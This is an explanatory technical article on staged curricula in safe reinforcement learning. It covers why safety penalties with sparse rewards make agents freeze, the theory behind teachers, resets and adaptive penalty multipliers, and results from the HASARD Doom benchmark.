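# Staged training for safe reinforcement learning when rewards are rare

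## Why a safety penalty and a rare reward can teach an agent to do nothing

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. Engineers use the method for robots, games and language models that carry out tasks. In many of these settings, some mistakes do real damage, so the designer penalizes them. If penalties are frequent and rewards for success are rare, the agent can learn to do almost nothing.

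One remedy is to train the agent in stages that end in the real task, a sequence called a curriculum. This gives the agent a chance to become competent before the safety penalty applies in full. Whether it removes the problem or only delays it depends partly on simple arithmetic.

### Reward, cost and the safety budget

An episode is one run of the task, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which favours quick success. In an example from the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a final reward of 1 with a discount factor of 0.99 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps and 0.84 if it needs 17.

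A reward is sparse if the agent receives it only at rare events, such as reaching the goal, and dense if the agent also receives it for getting closer. A sparse reward is easier to specify because the designer only has to recognise success, but an agent that has never succeeded learns little from it.

Safe reinforcement learning usually records danger in a separate number, the cost. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, use the simplest version: 1 when the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average and C(π) for its average total cost. The standard formulation, which *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) sets out compactly, is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

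maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the safety budget, the expected cost that the designer allows. A budget of zero permits no violations. In most tasks an agent that never moves has zero cost, so doing nothing satisfies the constraint for any budget. But doing nothing is a poor policy whenever another policy reaches the goal within the budget.

Many algorithms handle the constraint by folding it into the reward. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes, an ordinary learning algorithm then trains on

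reward − λ × cost

where λ, the multiplier, turns cost into a penalty. The full formula charges only for cost above the budget, but for a given λ that shifts every policy's score by the same amount and leaves their ranking alone. A designer can fix the multiplier by hand or let it adapt, in which case, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it tends to rise while the agent breaks the constraint and fall otherwise.

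### A worked example

Take an agent that must cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 6. That is the goal reward in Turchetta and colleagues' version of Frozen Lake, a small grid world with hazards; the other numbers here are illustrative. An untrained agent that sets out for the goal succeeds with probability 0.02 and commits 0.4 violations on average. With a multiplier of 1, an attempt is worth

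6 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.12 − 0.4 = −0.28

Staying put is worth 0, so the agent does better by not trying. An attempt breaks even when the penalty multiplier equals its expected reward divided by its expected cost, 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3. With any larger multiplier, the agent does better by staying put.

The goal and penalty stay the same, but the agent now practises under protection until it succeeds with probability 0.8 and averages 0.05 violations per attempt. An attempt is then worth 4.8 − 0.05 = 4.75, and the break-even multiplier is 4.8 / 0.05 = 96.

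Simply choosing a lighter penalty becomes a problem when the comparison includes a third policy, a skilled but reckless shortcut that succeeds with probability 0.9 and commits 0.8 violations.

| Behaviour | Value at λ = 0.2 | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 100 | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Untrained attempt | 0.04 | −0.28 | −39.88 | 0.3 |
| Skilled, careful route | 4.79 | 4.75 | −0.20 | 96 |
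| Skilled, reckless shortcut | 5.24 | 4.60 | −74.60 | 6.75 |

With a multiplier of 0.2, the beginner keeps trying, but the skilled agent prefers the shortcut. The careful route beats the shortcut only when the multiplier exceeds 0.8, and the beginner has reason to give up at values well below that. No constant multiplier therefore works both early and late in training. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, described the same problem in obstacle avoidance, where low collision penalties lead to reckless movement and high ones discourage exploration. *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty under which an optimal policy minimises the chance of reaching unsafe states. That penalty may still be too large for a beginner, whose policy is far from optimal. *CSPO* (2026) reports that penalty methods often need large coefficients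 that differ from problem to problem, which can make the agent overly conservative.

If the budget is zero and even the best route to the goal carries a 0.05 risk, staying put is the right answer to the problem as posed. An agent that stays put is evidence of a learning failure only if a better policy was available within the budget.

### Why the agent stays stuck

The arithmetic explains why an agent stops trying early in training. Because the agent learns about attempts by making them, it then fails to discover that trying could be worthwhile later on.

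Let p be the probability that the agent makes an attempt in a given episode, and let a single adjustable number control p through an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The average penalised return is −0.28p, and its slope with respect to the adjustable number is −0.28 × p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the slope is −0.07, which pushes the agent firmly towards inaction. At p = 0.01 it is about −0.003, and the agent has nearly stopped changing. Between these two points, the average return rises from −0.14 to −0.0028, which looks like progress on a training chart, but the success rate falls from one episode in 100 to one in 5,000. The factor p(1 − p) also shrinks any push towards making attempts, so an agent that has almost stopped trying responds only weakly even if attempts come to have a positive average return.

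Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved a result of this kind for language models that earn 1 for a correct answer, lose λ for a wrong one and get 0 for abstaining. If answering every question loses on average, then under their conditions the model drifts towards always abstaining. Its average reward rises towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. Within ten training updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. This collapse requires settings shared across many questions, so that losses on hard questions suppress answers to easy ones. A learner with a separate setting for each question would keep answering the ones it gets right. Applying the result to a robot is an analogy, since abstaining is one action and standing still is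 a long series of them, but a robot's neural network also shares its settings across situations.

Bad early experience can do similar damage by distorting the agent's value estimates. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) links over-caution to primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's first experiences. Heavy penalties at the start of training lead the agent to overestimate risk everywhere, so it avoids the places where it could have corrected the estimate. The paper's grid-world agent could not stand still, so it moved back and forth between two or three cells near its starting point until time ran out. This counts as freezing, which here means any learned policy that avoids penalties by doing very little and so does not reach the goal.

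An early example is the Atari game Pitfall, which has 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms and small losses for many actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reported that random exploration finds more losses than gains, so many simpler agents learn to stay put. *Go-Explore* (2019) described the resulting policy as one that "effectively does nothing". A good policy did exist, since agents in *First return, then explore* (2020) later averaged 102,571 points, close to the maximum of 112,000.

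A penalty pushes an agent towards inaction more strongly when safety and success conflict. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with penalties for forbidden steps, such as acting before checking a precondition. With the penalty alone, success fell to zero in every run. When training also included a reward for finishing the task, credit for compliant steps and a few demonstrations, the agents kept their success rate and level of activity while violations nearly vanished. Li and Shi therefore call the collapse a wiring error, but their agents could obey the rules without giving up any success. Where the only route to the goal runs beside a hazard, an agent early in training cannot separate the two so easily, and adding a task reward that it almost never collects changes little.

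### Four ways to stage the training

A curriculum is meant to move the agent from the second row of the table to the third before it learns to do nothing. Researchers have tried four main kinds, which change different numbers in the example.

Rescue limits the consequences of a mistake. A program called the teacher watches the learner, called the student, and applies an intervention, a rule that moves the student to a safe state when it enters a dangerous zone. Turchetta and colleagues compare this to training wheels on a bicycle. The teacher does not need to know how to perform the task, and the student can keep exploring after its first error. Rescues do not reduce the student's reward, but a separate limit on their number discourages the student from relying on them.

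The designer, or an algorithm, can make the task easier by varying the context, meaning settings such as the goal's position and size, so that even clumsy attempts sometimes succeed. A small increase in the chance of success can be enough. With a multiplier of 1 and 0.4 violations per attempt, trying becomes better than staying put once that chance rises from 0.02 to about 0.07.

A third approach postpones the penalty. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) first train robots in simulation on the task reward alone, then phase in terms for qualities such as smoothness and low effort. One trap they want to avoid is a robot staying still to save energy. In the example, postponing the penalty means starting with a multiplier below 0.3. Violations carry no penalty during the early stage, so the approach offers no protection then, and if that stage takes place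 outside a simulator, the violations are real.

With learned resets, the agent trains a second policy, the reset policy, to return the environment to its starting state. The agent can hand over control to this policy before doing something irreversible, which lowers the 0.4 violations without ready-made interventions. Turchetta and colleagues, who use ready-made interventions, cite work by Eysenbach and colleagues in 2018 as an example of learning such safety controllers.

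### Dying early and wandering

An agent that never reaches the goal may be dying early rather than standing still, which happens when ending the episode scores better than continuing it. Consider a version of the example in which each step subtracts 0.05 from the score, episodes last at most 100 steps and any violation ends the episode. With a multiplier of 1, standing still scores −5. A search that lasts 60 steps on average, with the beginner's earlier odds, scores 0.12 − 0.4 − 3 = −3.28. Walking straight into a hazard on the fifth step scores −1.25, the best of the three.

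*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) showed theoretically that idealised agents seek death when rewards are negative and avoid it when rewards are positive. Experiments in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) support this for agents that learn from demonstrations. In tasks with several ways to end an episode, negative rewards at each step led to shorter episodes and fewer successes than neutral ones. Positive rewards made the agents prolong episodes until the time limit, which can look like freezing although no penalty caused it. A robot-arm study, *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), may contain another case. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, a policy without the study's extra safety term ended up colliding every time. The reward in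 the main experiments subtracts the distance to the goal and a further 0.05 at each step. If the preliminary runs used similar terms, ending the episode early would have avoided further penalties.

A wandering agent, by contrast, keeps moving but never finds the goal. Its problem is a lack of information. Li and Shi show this for a common training method that scores each attempt against the average of a group. If every attempt in the group fails, all the scores are equal and the policy does not change. On one chain of file-handling tasks, 65 per cent of updates left the policy unchanged for this reason when the agent received only the final reward. Reducing a penalty does not help such an agent, but easier tasks might.

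All three failures give a success rate of zero, but episode length, safety cost and distance travelled can usually distinguish them. A frozen agent has long episodes, low cost and little movement. An agent that dies early has short episodes and high cost, while a wandering agent travels farther. Low cost can be misleading while a teacher is present. In Turchetta and colleagues' Frozen Lake experiment, students under a hard reset, which returned them to the start after each dangerous step, finished with zero success and zero training failures. The teacher guaranteed that there would be no training failures, so their absence does not show that the students were cautious. The paper attributes the lack of success to too little exploration.

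### Prevented, postponed or unnecessary

A high score during a protected stage is weak evidence about whether the agent will freeze later, because protection changes the success and violation rates that cause freezing. Suppose the practised agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time with its teacher present, but only 5 per cent of the time, with 0.5 violations per attempt, once the teacher has gone. Its break-even multiplier is then 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The real multiplier is 1, which is above break-even, so training again pushes the agent to stop trying.

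The test of a curriculum is therefore whether the agent still reaches the goal after long training in the final stage, under the full penalty. If it does, the curriculum prevents freezing. If success collapses after the switch to that stage, the curriculum only postpones it. The curriculum was unnecessary if an agent trained on the real task with the full penalty from the start recovers by itself.

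The test requires training the agent further after the switch while measuring its success, and comparing it with an agent that never had a curriculum. In the same Frozen Lake experiment, students who trained with no teacher reached a success rate of 0.768, against 0.960 for those with the best curriculum. Freezing evidently did not hold the untaught students back, so the curriculum was unnecessary for preventing it. The curriculum was still worth having, because the untaught students failed about 3,076 times on average during training and the taught students never failed.

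The length of training affects both sides of the comparison. Che and colleagues found that escape from near-total abstention is possible but can come extremely late, and they saw one such late escape in a single run of a larger model. An experimenter who stops early could mistake a slow recovery for permanent freezing, and conclude that a curriculum prevented the freezing when it only shortened it. Stopping soon after the last switch could also miss a collapse that has only begun.

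## What theory guarantees about staged training

Most formal results on staged training concern safety. They show when a student stays out of danger under a teacher, and when a policy learned under a teacher remains safe without one. Some results also guarantee progress, but they come from related problems and rely on assumptions that are harder to meet.

### How a rescue changes the task

Turchetta and colleagues define an intervention by a set of trigger states, where the teacher steps in, and a reset distribution over states outside that set, from which the teacher draws the student's new state. In a grid world with holes, the trigger set might be the holes and every square next to one, and the reset might return the student to where it was one step earlier.

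Each intervention turns the original CMDP into a slightly different one. Outside the trigger states, the student's actions have their usual effects. In a trigger state they have none: the reset distribution determines the next state, and the student earns nothing for that step. Under intervention i, the student's problem is

maximise R_i(π) subject to C_i(π) ≤ κ_i and N_i(π) ≤ τ_i

R_i(π) and C_i(π) are the average reward and the average number of visits to unsafe states while the teacher is present. N_i(π) is the average number of visits to trigger states, which equals the average number of rescues. The teacher sets the tolerances κ_i for unsafe states and τ_i for rescues. In the original task, an unsafe state ends the episode, so the average cost C(π) is the probability of failure.

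### Safety after training and during it

Proposition 1 concerns the moment when the teacher leaves. If

τ_i + κ_i ≤ d

then every policy that respects both tolerances with the teacher present also respects the original safety budget d without the teacher. (Turchetta and colleagues write κ for d.)

The proof divides episodes by whether the student ever enters a trigger state. If it never does, the teacher never acts, so the episode is equally likely with or without a teacher. Failures in these episodes therefore have a total probability of at most κ_i. If the student does enter a trigger state, the task is identical with or without a teacher up to that moment, so the probability of getting there is the same. That probability is at most τ_i, because each such episode contains at least one rescue when the teacher is present, and the average number of rescues is at most τ_i. The proof then assumes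 the worst case, in which all of these episodes end in failure without a teacher. Adding the two bounds gives a failure probability of at most τ_i + κ_i.

With a budget of 0.1 and no tolerance for unsafe states, the teacher can allow one rescue in ten episodes. With a budget of zero, the tolerances for unsafe states and rescues must both be zero, so a policy qualifies only if it never triggers a rescue. The bound is conservative because a student in a trigger state might have reached safety without help.

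Proposition 2 guarantees that a student starting in a safe state stays safe at every step of training if the trigger set contains every unsafe state and no action taken outside the trigger set can lead directly into an unsafe state. A student outside the trigger set therefore cannot reach an unsafe state in one step, and a student that enters the trigger set is reset to a state outside it. The proposition refers to an optimal student, but the proof works for any policy, including a beginner's random one.

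The framework rests on these assumptions:

- The teacher receives a fixed set of interventions before training starts.
- The teacher cannot intervene once training is over.
- Every intervention meets the conditions of Proposition 2, which means among other things that resets always work.
- The student's learning algorithm eventually finds a policy within the tolerances if one exists, and training lasts much longer than this takes for at least one intervention.

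Each of these interventions keeps training safe, so any sequence of them does too. The propositions therefore give no reason to prefer one order of stages to another, and Turchetta and colleagues search for a good order by experiment.

### A frozen student meets every condition

The last assumption requires only a policy within the tolerances. Where standing still is safe, a student that stands still never enters a trigger state and never needs a rescue, so it satisfies the constraints for every κ_i and τ_i, including zero. Neither proposition involves reward, and both hold for this student, which is safe with or without a teacher.

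Proposition 1 also does not guarantee the converse, since a policy that is safe without the teacher may break the teacher's limits. For example, if the only path to the goal crosses a trigger square and the teacher's limit is zero rescues, that stage allows no policy that can reach the goal, and standing still may be the best policy left.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, put a limit on how much reward an intervention can cost. Their method hands control to a backup policy whenever the student proposes an action that is riskier than the backup's own choice by more than a set threshold. For the student, the episode then ends with a reward of −1. Suppose the student learns a policy whose score in this supervised task is within ε of the best possible. Without the teacher, that policy falls short of any comparison policy by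 at most

2P / (1 − γ) + ε

where γ is the discount factor and P is the probability, with later events counting for less, that the teacher would have overridden the comparison policy. With sound risk estimates and a threshold of zero, its probability of failure exceeds the backup policy's by at most ε.

This guarantee bounds the loss in reward, but it doesn't rule out freezing, because a frozen policy scores far below the best and so only makes ε large. The rescue penalty can itself cause freezing, as a safety penalty can, if an agent early in training triggers rescues far more often than it reaches the goal. The bound is also weak for sparse rewards. With γ = 0.99 and P = 0.01, its first term is 2, which is more than the value of a single goal reward of 1.

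Wagener and colleagues add a condition for rescuers that can do things the student cannot, such as the teacher in Turchetta and colleagues' framework. Wherever the rescuer would step in, the student must have an action that avoids the rescue. Otherwise, the best policy under supervision may be to collect reward and then accept the rescue, in which case the student has not learned to be safe alone.

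### The best policy stays the same

If the last stage is the real task with its full penalty, earlier stages don't change the best policy, because it depends on the task's reward, cost and dynamics and not on how the agent trained. Only the agent's own state carries over between stages. For example, the student agents in Turchetta and colleagues' work keep their policy and value estimates when the intervention changes. But their last training stage still includes a teacher, and they then face the original task without further training. Proposition 1 can guarantee that safety carries over to the original task, but the framework has no equivalent guarantee for reward.

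Zhou (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, tested a simpler kind of reset that returns agents to the start at random times. On a task with a cliff, these resets sped up learning without changing the optimal policy, whereas altering the discount factor does change it.

In *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2022) calculated how much a good starting point can reduce the number of updates a learner needs. Their learner improves its policy by noisy gradient steps in a task with S states. Earlier theory guaranteed success from an arbitrary start after on the order of S^(2S³) updates, which is exponential in S. If each task in a curriculum is close enough to the one before, the solution to one is a near-optimal start for the next, and roughly S updates per task suffice.

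Both figures are upper bounds on the number of updates needed, so comparing them does not prove that a learner without a curriculum must take exponentially long. The first figure is also far too large to serve as a prediction, at about 6 × 10²⁵ even for three states. The theorem also requires neighbouring tasks to differ by no more than about 1/S² in their settings, and a near-optimal policy for the first task. Li and colleagues suggest that a walking robot's first task could be standing still (a target speed of zero). Their analysis has no safety constraint, and with a heavy penalty for falling, the robot would learn the frozen policy from this first task.

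### When an adaptive penalty releases a frozen agent

A multiplier that adapts during training can sometimes free a frozen agent without any curriculum. The usual update rule follows from the constrained problem. Combine reward and constraint in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The agent changes π to raise L, and the algorithm changes λ to lower it. The slope of L with respect to λ is d − C(π). A step of size η against that slope, with a floor at zero so that danger never earns a bonus, gives

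λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

A frozen agent has C = 0. If d is positive, each update lowers the multiplier by ηd until it reaches zero. In the earlier worked example, the multiplier was 1 and the beginner's break-even value was 0.3. With η = 0.05, the multiplier takes 140 updates to fall that far if d = 0.1, and 1,400 if d = 0.01. If d = 0 or the multiplier is fixed by hand, the penalty stays where it was when the agent froze.

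This derivation agrees with published analyses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the learned multiplier can fall once the policy has become safely conservative. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) show that the best multiplier for a fixed policy is zero if cost is below the budget and as large as allowed if cost is above it. If the two are equal, every allowed value is equally good. This last case includes a frozen agent with a zero budget, so nothing pulls its multiplier down.

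*Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (Nguyen and Cheng, 2023) provides a second check because its constraint has a budget of zero. Each update to the penalty multiplier adds a multiple of the estimated cost, which cannot be negative, and then keeps the result within preset bounds. The paper also proves that if one multiplier solves the problem, the same multiplier plus 1 does too, so reaching a solution does not require an oversized penalty to shrink.

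The zero-budget trap comes from the plain update rule, and a designer can remove it. Yu and colleagues note that adding a small regularization term on the square of the multiplier makes zero the multiplier's best value whenever cost is at or below the budget. The penalty on a frozen agent then falls even if the budget is zero, although it rises again with the agent's next violation.

The multiplier falling to zero is only the first step to recovery. Suppose the beginner from the worked example then starts trying again. Its attempts average 0.4 violations each, so it exceeds a budget of 0.1 per episode once it tries in more than a quarter of episodes. The multiplier then climbs, and above 0.3 it discourages attempts again. In the simple model from the first section, where a single adjustable number determines the probability of trying, the attempt rate and the multiplier circle around 25 per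 cent and 0.3 without settling there.

That 25 per cent is also the most an agent with the beginner's skill can practise within the constraint. At a success rate of 0.02 per attempt, this much practice yields an average of one success in 200 episodes. A budget of 0.01 yields one in 2,000, and a budget of zero allows no attempts. *AutoCost* (2023) notes that an expected cost of zero is equivalent to safety in every state. If practice makes attempts safer, the same budget allows more of them. At 0.05 violations per attempt, for example, the agent could try in every episode within a budget of 0.1.

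The circling is a known problem. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel model the policy's parameters and the multiplier together as an oscillator. To damp the swings, they add terms to the multiplier's update that respond to the current violation and its trend. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls instability a widely recognised difficulty, even with one multiplier. It adds that a neural network that sets a separate multiplier for each state can wrongly penalise safe areas near hazards. If the goal lies in such an area, this would discourage the attempts the agent needs to make.

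The same reasoning applies to limits on rescues. In Turchetta and colleagues' Frozen Lake experiment, the soft resets allowed 0.1 rescues per episode and the hard reset allowed none. Their students' update rule multiplies the penalty instead of adding to it, but a frozen student under the hard reset still meets its limit exactly, so the rule does not lower the penalty. This may have contributed to the zero success rate under that reset, but success rates alone cannot distinguish this effect from too little exploration.

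### Safety as the ability to return

Trigger states require someone to know in advance where the danger is. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety by whether the agent can get home. At a random time, the agent is recalled and switches from its exploration policy to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy then brings the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. For example, a learning helicopter's exploration policy would be δ-safe if the helicopter could land with probability at least δ when the experiment ended.

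The definition applies to policies because a list of safe states is not enough. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state but differ in what they do afterwards. They also require a single return policy that works across the environments the agent considers possible. Entering a place with two exits is therefore unsafe if the agent knows that one leads back and the other is fatal, but not which is which. Turchetta and colleagues can work with sets of states because they assume the teacher's reset succeeds from every trigger state.

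Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel substitute a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Their algorithm first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that keeps the agent likely enough to return. Exploration remains safe but may miss places that the exact definition would have allowed. Methods that train a reset policy to undo the agent's actions apply the same idea.

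An agent that never leaves its starting state can always return to it, so requiring reversibility does not rule out an agent that stays put either. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent moves because it gets a bonus for transitions it knows little about, and it stops exploring only when no bonus is left. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause take a similar approach in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). Their agent may start from a single safe state with an action that leads back to it, so it could stay there indefinitely. It visits only states that it believes are safe and that it can return from. Among those that could enlarge the safe set, it picks the one it is most uncertain about.

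### Guarantees that rule out permanent freezing

Some theorems cover progress, usually in terms of regret, which is the total reward an agent loses during learning relative to a comparison policy. If the comparison policy earns more than standing still does, an agent that never moves loses about the same amount in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to time. A theorem that guarantees slower growth therefore guarantees that the agent won't stand still forever.

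Nguyen and Cheng proved such a result for learning with few manual resets. They treat any state that would need a person's help as unsafe and set the budget to zero. In their main example, both regret and the number of manual resets grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore doubles the bound on each total, which halves the bound on the average per episode. Many proofs about CMDPs assume that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget. No policy can meet that condition when the budget is zero, and their proof does not require it.

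The agent avoids freezing because the algorithm overestimates the reward and underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried. This optimism causes failures during training. The theorem also assumes that every episode begins in a state from which some policy can avoid a manual reset, and that rewards, costs and dynamics are linear in known features. Regret is measured from the states where the agent's episodes begin, so drifting into a poor region adds to regret only if the agent could have done better from there or needed a reset. *NeoRL* (2024) gives a regret bound for nonlinear systems that run as one unbroken episode. Its analysis is harder than usual because there are no regular resets to keep the agent near its starting point and away from states from which it cannot recover.

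Optimism is not enough when some mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No algorithm can guarantee a good outcome without further information, so the paper's agent can ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do in the current state. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to zero. The agent needs no resets, but it must be able to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

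Unlike Turchetta and colleagues' teacher, this mentor has to know how to perform the task. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of state dimensions, n, increases. The regret bound grows with time T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so halving the bound on average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps for n = 1 and about four million times as many for n = 10.

The algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is guaranteed, with high probability, to stay safe during learning and to find a near-optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. It draws many plausible models of the world and accepts a policy only if the policy stays within a tightened safety limit in all of them. Exploration is also a constraint. Until the remaining uncertainty is small, each policy must gather enough information, which rules out a policy that stands still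 and learns nothing new.

The guarantee requires the designer to start with a model that has a known limit on its error, and at least one policy whose expected cost is below the budget by some margin in every world consistent with that model. Standing still can serve as this first policy if it is safe and the budget is positive. If the budget is zero, no policy can have a margin, so the guarantee does not apply.

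## Benchmark measurements of inaction without a curriculum

Researchers can train the same agent with several penalties to see when it stops acting in practice. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) did this in *HASARD*, a benchmark of six tasks set in the video game Doom. The agent sees the game in first person, and an episode lasts up to 60 seconds. Each task has three difficulty levels and is designed so that a good enough player can always avoid cost.

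Their main experiments compare six algorithms, using five random seeds and 500 million training steps per run. All six build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. Plain PPO ignores cost. PPOCost subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, as in the worked example. PPOLag adapts the multiplier during training, and PPOPID also adapts it, using the damping terms that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced. PPOSauté adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations, and P3O raises its penalty while the agent breaks the constraint.

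### A sweep of fixed penalties

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOCost on the easiest level of each task with four multipliers. Each entry below gives the published final reward, then the cost.

| Task | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden: deliver weapons without overloading | 16.40 / 9.09 | 3.86 / 1.64 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Remedy Rush: collect health items, avoid harmful ones | 94.94 / 50.49 | 57.04 / 23.06 | 18.30 / 6.03 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
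| Collateral Damage: fire rockets at enemies, spare bystanders | 109.61 / 41.34 | 86.67 / 33.23 | 64.79 / 24.60 | 30.41 / 8.55 |
| Volcanic Venture: collect items, avoid lava | 128.61 / 92.23 | 42.30 / 19.13 | 25.93 / 6.00 | 17.64 / 2.12 |
| Precipice Plunge: descend a cave without harmful falls | 609.65 / 408.35 | 441.61 / 399.14 | 196.93 / 2.29 | 203.46 / 1.20 |
| Detonator's Dilemma: explode barrels, spare bystanders | 35.27 / 13.25 | 27.93 / 10.28 | 18.39 / 6.37 | 0.57 / 0.20 |

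With a multiplier of 2, the agent earned nothing in Armament Burden and Remedy Rush and incurred almost no cost. In Remedy Rush, this is strong evidence of freezing, because the easiest level starts with 30 small health items and 40 harmful ones scattered over the map, and an agent that wandered would pick up some of each. The result was nearly the same in Detonator's Dilemma, but the agent still scored 17.64 in Volcanic Venture. In Precipice Plunge, where any descent earns reward, a heavier penalty mainly taught the agent to stop falling.

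The rewards in the first two columns look too high. Reaching the bottom of the cave in Precipice Plunge is worth about 243, but the table lists 609.65 and 441.61. Subtracting 0.9 times the cost from the first figure and 0.5 times the cost from the second gives 242 both times. The software probably added back the full cost after training had subtracted only part of it. This error would not affect the results at a multiplier of 1, and it would change the two zeros at a multiplier of 2 by at most 0.04.

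It also does not explain why PPOCost with a multiplier of 1 scored 5.47 in Armament Burden at a cost of 3.67 in the main comparison, but 0.13 at a cost of 0.10 in the sweep. Tomilin and colleagues give no reason. Their appendix has two different lists of weapon weights, and the heaviest weapon weighs 1 in one and 6 in the other, so the two experiments may have used different versions of the task. Alternatively, some runs may have frozen while others did not, which an average over seeds would hide. The multiplier at which agents freeze in this task is therefore uncertain.

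### Whether a better policy was available

In Remedy Rush, the agent that stood still could have done better under the same penalty. On the same level, PPOPID reached a reward of 38.19 at a cost of 4.90. With a penalty multiplier of 2, that policy scores 38.19 − 2 × 4.90 = 28.39, while standing still scores 0. The policy scores higher than standing still for any multiplier below about 7.8.

The comparison is less direct for Armament Burden, because PPOPID's policy earned 8.99 at a cost of 49.79 and would be worse than doing nothing. But in a stricter version of the task, where overloading makes the agent drop everything, plain PPO learned to avoid the heavy weapons. It earned 13.97 and overloaded itself about once in 14 episodes, so a nearly cost-free policy existed in this task too.

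The agent froze at a lower multiplier on harder levels. With a multiplier of 1, PPOCost scored 0.01 on both of the harder Remedy Rush levels, while PPOPID scored 32.92 and 13.51 at costs of about 5. A penalty can also help. On the second level of Armament Burden, PPOCost scored 7.59 against 4.24 for plain PPO, probably because overloaded agents move slowly.

None of these tasks has a truly sparse reward. Tomilin and colleagues describe the rewards as relatively dense, and an untrained agent will probably collect some by accident, yet agents can evidently still freeze. Reward vanished at the lowest multiplier in the sweep in Armament Burden, where the agent must find a weapon and carry it home before it earns anything. This would be expected if delayed rewards make freezing more likely, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

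### Training with no allowance for violations

Tomilin and colleagues also tested three algorithms on the easiest levels with a safety budget of zero. In this version, a violation ends the episode or causes a severe setback in the game. Each entry again lists reward first, then cost.

| Task | PPO | PPOCost | PPOLag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 13.97 / 0.70 | 5.19 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
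| Remedy Rush | 18.09 / 8.28 | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.19 |
| Collateral Damage | 10.12 / 9.40 | 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.54 |
| Volcanic Venture | 15.47 / 1,410 | 0.65 / 15.83 | 1.15 / 12.49 |
| Precipice Plunge | 38.40 / 10.00 | 37.00 / 10.00 | 194.4 / 0.65 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 3.73 / 12.52 | 0.67 / 0.87 | 0.03 / 0.13 |

PPOLag earned almost nothing in five of the six tasks. Tomilin and colleagues report that both PPOLag and PPOCost kept choosing the game's "no operation" action, though they do not publish a count. In Armament Burden, PPOCost's fixed penalty did much better than PPOLag's adaptive one. This result fits the earlier analysis, in which a plain adaptive multiplier cannot fall when the budget is zero.

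Precipice Plunge is the exception. PPOLag learned to climb down without falling in most episodes. The other two agents scored low because they jumped and died from the damage, which ended the episode early. Tomilin and colleagues suggest gradually lowering the budget to zero as a remedy, but leave this for future work.

A zero budget can suppress useful behaviour even without a multiplier. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, analyse constrained policy optimization (CPO), which looks for the best safe policy close to the current one and, if there is none, reduces cost as fast as it can. In their example, the agent must enter a second state to earn a reward, and there one action is safe and rewarded while the other risks a cost. An agent that still sometimes picks the risky action can reduce its cost by entering the state less often, so CPO never makes it enter more often. If the agent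 enters the state half the time at first, it can never earn more than half of the available reward.

Wagner and colleagues change the update so that each step needs to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction. This lets the agent learn the safe action in a state instead of avoiding the state. They prove that the idealised version converges to the best zero-cost policy in finite problems, provided such a policy exists. Their method assumes that violations during training do no harm, for instance because training takes place in a simulator.

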